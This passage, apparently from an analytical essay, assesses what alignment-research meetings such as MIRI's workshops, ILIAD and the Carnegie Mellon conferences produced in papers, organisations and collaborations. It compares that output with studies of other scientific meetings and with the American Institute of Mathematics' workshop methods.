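Suppose a sequence has 1,000 binary outcomes. One expert covers the first half and always gives the true outcome a probability of 0.9, for a surprise of 0.152 bits per outcome, or 76 bits in total. Another covers the second half and always gives the true outcome a probability of 0.8, for a total of 161 bits. If it takes 130 bits to describe both experts and when they switch, the combined method's total surprise is at most about 367 bits, compared with 1,000 for giving every outcome a probability of 0.5. Chiang and Wyeth argue that ordinary Solomonoff induction has only a weak form of this property. Their bound for ordinary induction covers stretches of the sequence that are independent of each other, whereas in the reflective version each expert can use everything that came before.

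Only its date connects this work to ODYSSEY. Chiang and Wyeth credit no meeting, and neither is among the attendees named on the conference page that Longterm Wiki preserved. Wyeth launched a website and reading groups for research on closely related subjects twelve days before the conference opened, and Chiang and Wyeth could as easily have started working together through those. Wyeth also posts often on LessWrong, with 20 posts in the 380 days to 14 August 2026. If those posts had been spread at random, any given week would have had about a 31% chance of containing at least one.

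According to a note added to the post in February 2026, MIRI researchers had apparently already known about the connection, perhaps without publishing it. This is a better argument for meetings than the post's date, because a former MIRI researcher might have saved Chiang and Wyeth some work by mentioning the connection in conversation. Wyeth had talked with Demski at Carnegie Mellon five months before the post appeared, but the subject may not have come up.

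Another of Wyeth's papers has a much longer history. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, took up a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had raised. Two players meet in the same game again and again, and each tries to learn how the other plays. A player whose beliefs give the opponent's true strategy some positive probability, however small, will learn to predict the opponent. That small probability is the "grain of truth". It is surprisingly hard to make sure that both players have one:

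1. Each player assumes that the other chooses heads with some fixed probability, and tries to learn what it is.
2. The best reply depends on what the player has learned so far, so it changes during the game.
3. Neither player is then choosing heads with a fixed probability, and each has ruled out what the other is really doing.

No computer program can work out the best reply to a mixture of all the strategies that programs could follow, so a set of only computable strategies leaves out some best replies. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles, idealised devices like the one in the post with Chiang, to construct a set that includes every computable strategy and also the best replies to beliefs about the set. The strategies are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled.

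Wyeth announced this paper on the second day of ODYSSEY, but its title page is dated September 2024, six months before Wyeth's discussions with Demski at Carnegie Mellon. Its link to MIRI's workshops is stronger. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, and all three had attended MIRI's April 2013 workshop. Taylor is also an author of the 2025 paper, as is Jan Leike, whom MIRI lists at workshops in Oxford in November 2013 and Berkeley in June 2015.

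A count of the output of MIRI's workshops would probably miss a paper that appeared up to twelve years later, written by researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. It's also hard to say how much credit the workshops deserve, because Taylor and Fallenstein both went on to work at MIRI, where they had far more time to talk than at any workshop.

### New organisations and recruits

Alignment Journal is the best example of a new organisation because one can trace each step from the conference to its founding. Riedel helped run both issues of the Proceedings and applied the lessons to the Journal. Iliad's staff still give it significant operational support. Someone else might eventually have founded an alignment journal, since Vanessa Kosoy and others had wanted something similar. But the conference gave the founders two practice runs, while a group starting from nothing would have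 had to make its mistakes with archival papers.

The evidence indicates that Timaeus's founders used the Berkeley summit to raise money, but not that the summit brought them together.

AIXI Labs, which Wyeth and a co-founder announced in July 2026, has weaker links to the meetings, and the announcement doesn't credit any of them. It is named after AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in its program, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The founders want to study risks and safety measures in variants of this model, then apply the best ideas to real AI systems. AIXI Labs (2026) acknowledges grants from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which also paid for the Journal's first year. Its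 fiscal sponsor is Principles of Intelligence, the parent of Iliad and the Journal.

A shared sponsor and funders show that these organisations belong to one small network, whose members meet at conferences among other places, but they don't show that a conference caused anything. Wyeth is also becoming a less straightforward success for the Carnegie Mellon series. AIXI Labs reports in a footnote to the announcement that Wyeth now thinks powerful AI may come quite soon, and is moving from "curiosity-driven agent foundations" towards more direct work on safety.

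Some newer programmes aim to found research groups directly. In autumn 2025, PIBBSS (2025) advertised a six-week residency in applied mathematics and alignment, run jointly with Iliad. The organisers wanted residents to win philanthropic funding afterwards, either to start new groups or to support other research projects. Whether residents win funding can be checked, but a handful of funders support most of this field, so a resident who gets a grant has convinced much the same people who pay for the conferences.

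Recruitment should be easier to measure, because Iliad runs both a conference and programmes for newcomers. In August 2026 it held a special three-week Intensive at Lighthaven straight after its conference, AENEID, but applications had closed on 22 June, six weeks before AENEID opened. Applications for the autumn fellowship closed a week before the conference, so nobody could have applied to either programme because of something they heard there.

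A participant inspired by AENEID could have applied for the October fellowship, which took applications until 31 August. The fellowship was one of three extra cohorts that Iliad (2026) launched to bring people into the field sooner, because it thought little time was left before powerful AI. If Iliad asked applicants whether they had attended AENEID, their answers would give some evidence of whether the conference led people to apply. That evidence would need careful interpretation, because people who are already thinking of changing careers tend to go to conferences about the career they have in mind.

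### Output per person-day

MIRI's December 2013 workshop had 13 participants for seven days, or 91 person-days, and produced seven reports, one for every 13 person-days. The first ILIAD had about 120 people, and *Announcing ILIAD* gives its length as five days, or about 600 person-days. The organisers later released nine papers, one for every 67 person-days. On these figures, MIRI's workshop produced about five times as many papers or reports per person-day.

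| Meeting | Person-days | Output | Person-days per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, December 2013 | 91 | 7 reports | 13 |
| MIRI, July, November and December 2013 together | 224 | 7 reports | 32 |
| ILIAD 2024, if everyone stayed five days | 600 | 9 papers | 67 |
| ILIAD 2024, if everyone stayed seven days | 840 | 9 papers | 93 |

The comparison depends a lot on when the count starts. Several of the December reports built on results from the July and November workshops, as MIRI acknowledged when it released them. Eight people attended for a week in July and eleven for a week in November. Including their time raises the figure to 32 person-days per report and reduces ILIAD's disadvantage from about five times to about two. This still excludes the research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others did between the workshops.

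Participants wrote the December reports in a hurry, during the workshop or just after it. Most of the work on ILIAD's papers happened elsewhere, before or after the conference, so the figure of 67 person-days per paper doesn't measure the work that went into one. Most ILIAD participants also weren't trying to write a paper. MIRI had chosen its guests and problems in the hope of getting results that week, while people at ILIAD could usefully spend five days learning the basics of computational mechanics.

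The organisers preferred to leave papers out of the Proceedings if other venues could review them well, and gave almost all interpretability research as an example. That excludes much of the work by singular learning theorists and computational mechanics researchers. The table would not count a paper that began at ILIAD and went to a machine learning conference.

The number of papers also depends on how the organisers ask for them. The ODYSSEY organisers planned for about 25 submissions. With 100 people attending for five days, that would have been one submission per 20 person-days, close to MIRI's figure, even if the conversations were no better than the year before.

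To match MIRI's rate of one paper per 13 person-days, the first ILIAD would have had to produce 46 papers, about two for every five participants. A group of 120 researchers may well write that many in a year without attending a conference. Readers would therefore learn little from a better count without also knowing which papers the conference had caused.

### People who came to both series

Several people who attended MIRI's workshops later took part in ILIAD, the Carnegie Mellon conferences or the Journal. The table gives the clearest cases.

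| Person | At MIRI's workshops | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | From November 2012 | Adviser to the Alignment Journal |
| Andrew Critch | From April 2013 | Advertised attendee of ODYSSEY |
| Abram Demski | From July 2013 | Carnegie Mellon 2025; paper for ODYSSEY |
| Jacob Hilton | November 2013 and May 2015 | Advertised attendee of ODYSSEY |
| Scott Garrabrant | From May 2015 | Advertised speaker at the first ILIAD; Carnegie Mellon 2025 |
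| Vanessa Kosoy | May 2015 | Advertised speaker at the first ILIAD; senior editor of the Journal |
| Jess Riedel | June 2015 | Proceedings of ILIAD; managing editor of the Journal |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | August 2016 | Senior editor of the Journal |

Kosoy and Hilton attended the same three-day introduction to logical uncertainty in May 2015. A month later, Demski attended the one on Vingean reflection (trust in a more capable successor), as did Riedel, who was then at the Perimeter Institute, a physics research centre in Canada. Ten years later, the Proceedings that Riedel helped to run accepted Demski's paper on self-trust, a closely related subject.

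At least five of the 40 guests at MIRI's introductory workshops of 2015 (Demski, Garrabrant, Hilton, Kosoy and Riedel) appear again in this way. That is a large share for three-day events held a decade earlier, but MIRI's choice of guests may explain it just as well as anything that happened at the workshops. Demski and Hilton had already attended earlier workshops. Measuring the effect would require knowing what similar people who couldn't attend went on to do.

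A minority of the people ILIAD has advertised are former guests of MIRI. *Announcing ILIAD* and the preserved page for ODYSSEY together name 19 people, four of whom appear on MIRI's list of workshop participants: Critch, Garrabrant, Hilton and Kosoy. The true number could be higher, because MIRI didn't name the participants in its 2016 colloquium series. But most of the speakers on singular learning theory, computational mechanics and natural abstractions seem to have entered alignment research by routes other than MIRI.

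### What studies of other scientific meetings found

Economists have found ways to estimate the effect of a meeting. In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting at short notice, after the programme was settled. In *Lost in the Storm* (2018), Raquel Campos, Fernanda Leon and Ben McQuillin used the programme to identify people who would have met. Using data on 17,467 academics, they compared changes in co-authorship after the cancellation with changes around a similar conference that went ahead. They estimated that the cancellation made participants about 16% less likely to write papers together.

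This is strong evidence that conferences can create collaborations, because a hurricane keeps people apart regardless of how likely they were to work together, but the effect is modest. If 12 pairs of participants at an ILIAD conference went on to write papers together, an effect of 16% would mean that about two of those pairs would not have done so without the conference.

The true share for ILIAD could be larger or smaller. One meeting could matter more to alignment theorists, who may not meet another specialist for months if they miss ILIAD, than to political scientists, who have many other conferences and departments full of colleagues. But it could also matter less, because theorists already read and answer each other on LessWrong, and many live near Berkeley. An annual meeting of thousands of political scientists is also a poor guide to a meeting of 35 people in one building at Carnegie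 Mellon, where everyone meets everyone else.

Kevin Boudreau, Tom Brady and colleagues ran an experiment at Harvard Medical School, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017). They invited biomedical researchers to apply for grants and randomly assigned them to 90-minute sessions where they could share information about their work. A given pair of researchers had a 0.16% chance of applying for a grant together, which rose to 0.28% for pairs in the same session, an increase of 75%. The researchers all worked in the same university system already, yet they still had trouble finding suitable partners.

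An increase of 0.12 percentage points is tiny for any one pair, but the 120 people at the first ILIAD formed 7,140 pairs. If every pair had benefited as much as researchers in a Harvard session, the conference would have led to between eight and nine extra collaborations. That estimate is generous, because few people meet everybody. If each participant had serious conversations with 30 others over five days, about 1,800 pairs would have talked, and the estimate falls to about two. For a Carnegie Mellon conference of 35 people, which had 595 pairs, the same calculation gives less than one.

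These figures are very rough, but they suggest how much to expect from one meeting. An organiser who can name two new collaborations from one ILIAD conference is doing about as well as you would expect from the experiment. But the Harvard researchers had a reason to team up that conference visitors don't usually have, because they were applying for available money, and their joint applications were only plans to do research.

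Boudreau, Brady and colleagues also found larger effects for pairs in the same specialism. This is more encouraging for Carnegie Mellon, where nearly everyone works on agents, than for ILIAD, whose organisers want different schools to meet. But it doesn't settle which approach is better, because two decision theorists would probably have found each other eventually, while a statistician and a decision theorist who get on well at ILIAD might never have met otherwise.

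Neither study contains much evidence about the quality of the research. Researchers in a field that needs one important idea might reasonably prefer one good collaboration to eight ordinary ones.

The American Institute of Mathematics (AIM) has spent more than two decades designing meetings to create collaborations. Donaldson, Farmer and colleagues (2024) describe its workshops in *AIM*. Organisers start with about 22 invited mathematicians, and roughly a quarter of the places go to people who apply. Each day has only two talks, both in the morning. On Monday afternoon a moderator leads a discussion of open problems and writes each one on the board once the group has made it clear. The final list usually has between eight and thirty-eight problems.

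On each of the other afternoons the participants split into groups by a procedure that AIM arrived at through trial and error:

1. The organisers put about ten problems on the board.
2. Everyone votes for all the problems they would be happy to spend a few hours on.
3. Everyone then gets a single vote. The organisers go through the problems again, starting with the least popular.
4. Three or more votes make a group. Two people can choose to work together or take their votes back, and one person alone gets the vote back.

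Starting with the least popular problem makes sense. If the organisers started with the most popular, nearly everyone might join that group, and two people interested in something unusual would never find each other. The staff say they can't really explain why the procedure works so well.

AIM counts a workshop as successful if most participants start work on new problems, typically with new collaborators, and continue after they leave. It doesn't expect anyone to solve a problem during the week. By this standard, the seven reports of December 2013 matter less than whether their authors kept working together, and the number of papers in ILIAD's Proceedings hardly matters.

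AIM's experience applies fairly well to MIRI's long workshops, which were similar in size and length and also had a short list of problems. It applies less well to ILIAD, where participants propose their own sessions and nobody makes sure that strangers end up in the same group. AIM found that letting participants write their own problems on the board, or splitting them into small groups to think of problems, led to less discussion and less interesting lists. An unconference similarly relies on participants to come up with topics, although its sessions also serve other purposes, such as teaching.

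The evidence for AIM's methods comes from its own staff, who have no comparison group. More than 5,000 mathematicians have attended its workshops, and some of them would have collaborated anyway. AIM keeps public lists of the papers that result from its activities. It held 22 workshops online during the pandemic, and its staff admit that these were less effective than meeting in person. They attribute part of the difference to time zones and distractions at home, so this is only weak evidence that theorists need to meet in person.

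AIM's prize papers give some idea of how long a workshop takes to lead to a published paper. Since 2018 AIM has given an award for an outstanding paper that grew out of one of its activities, and Donaldson and colleagues list five winners. Two came from a programme in which four to six people work together for a week and can return in later years. MIRI's early workshops were somewhat like this, with several of the same people coming back each time, and the theorists' larger conferences are less so. The other three papers came from ordinary workshops held in October 2011, March 2012 and December 2018, and appeared in journals in 2014, 2016 and 2023.

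The journal caused part of each delay, and prize papers may take longer than most to publish. On the same timetable, the best paper from a collaboration formed at the first ILIAD would appear in a journal between 2027 and 2029.
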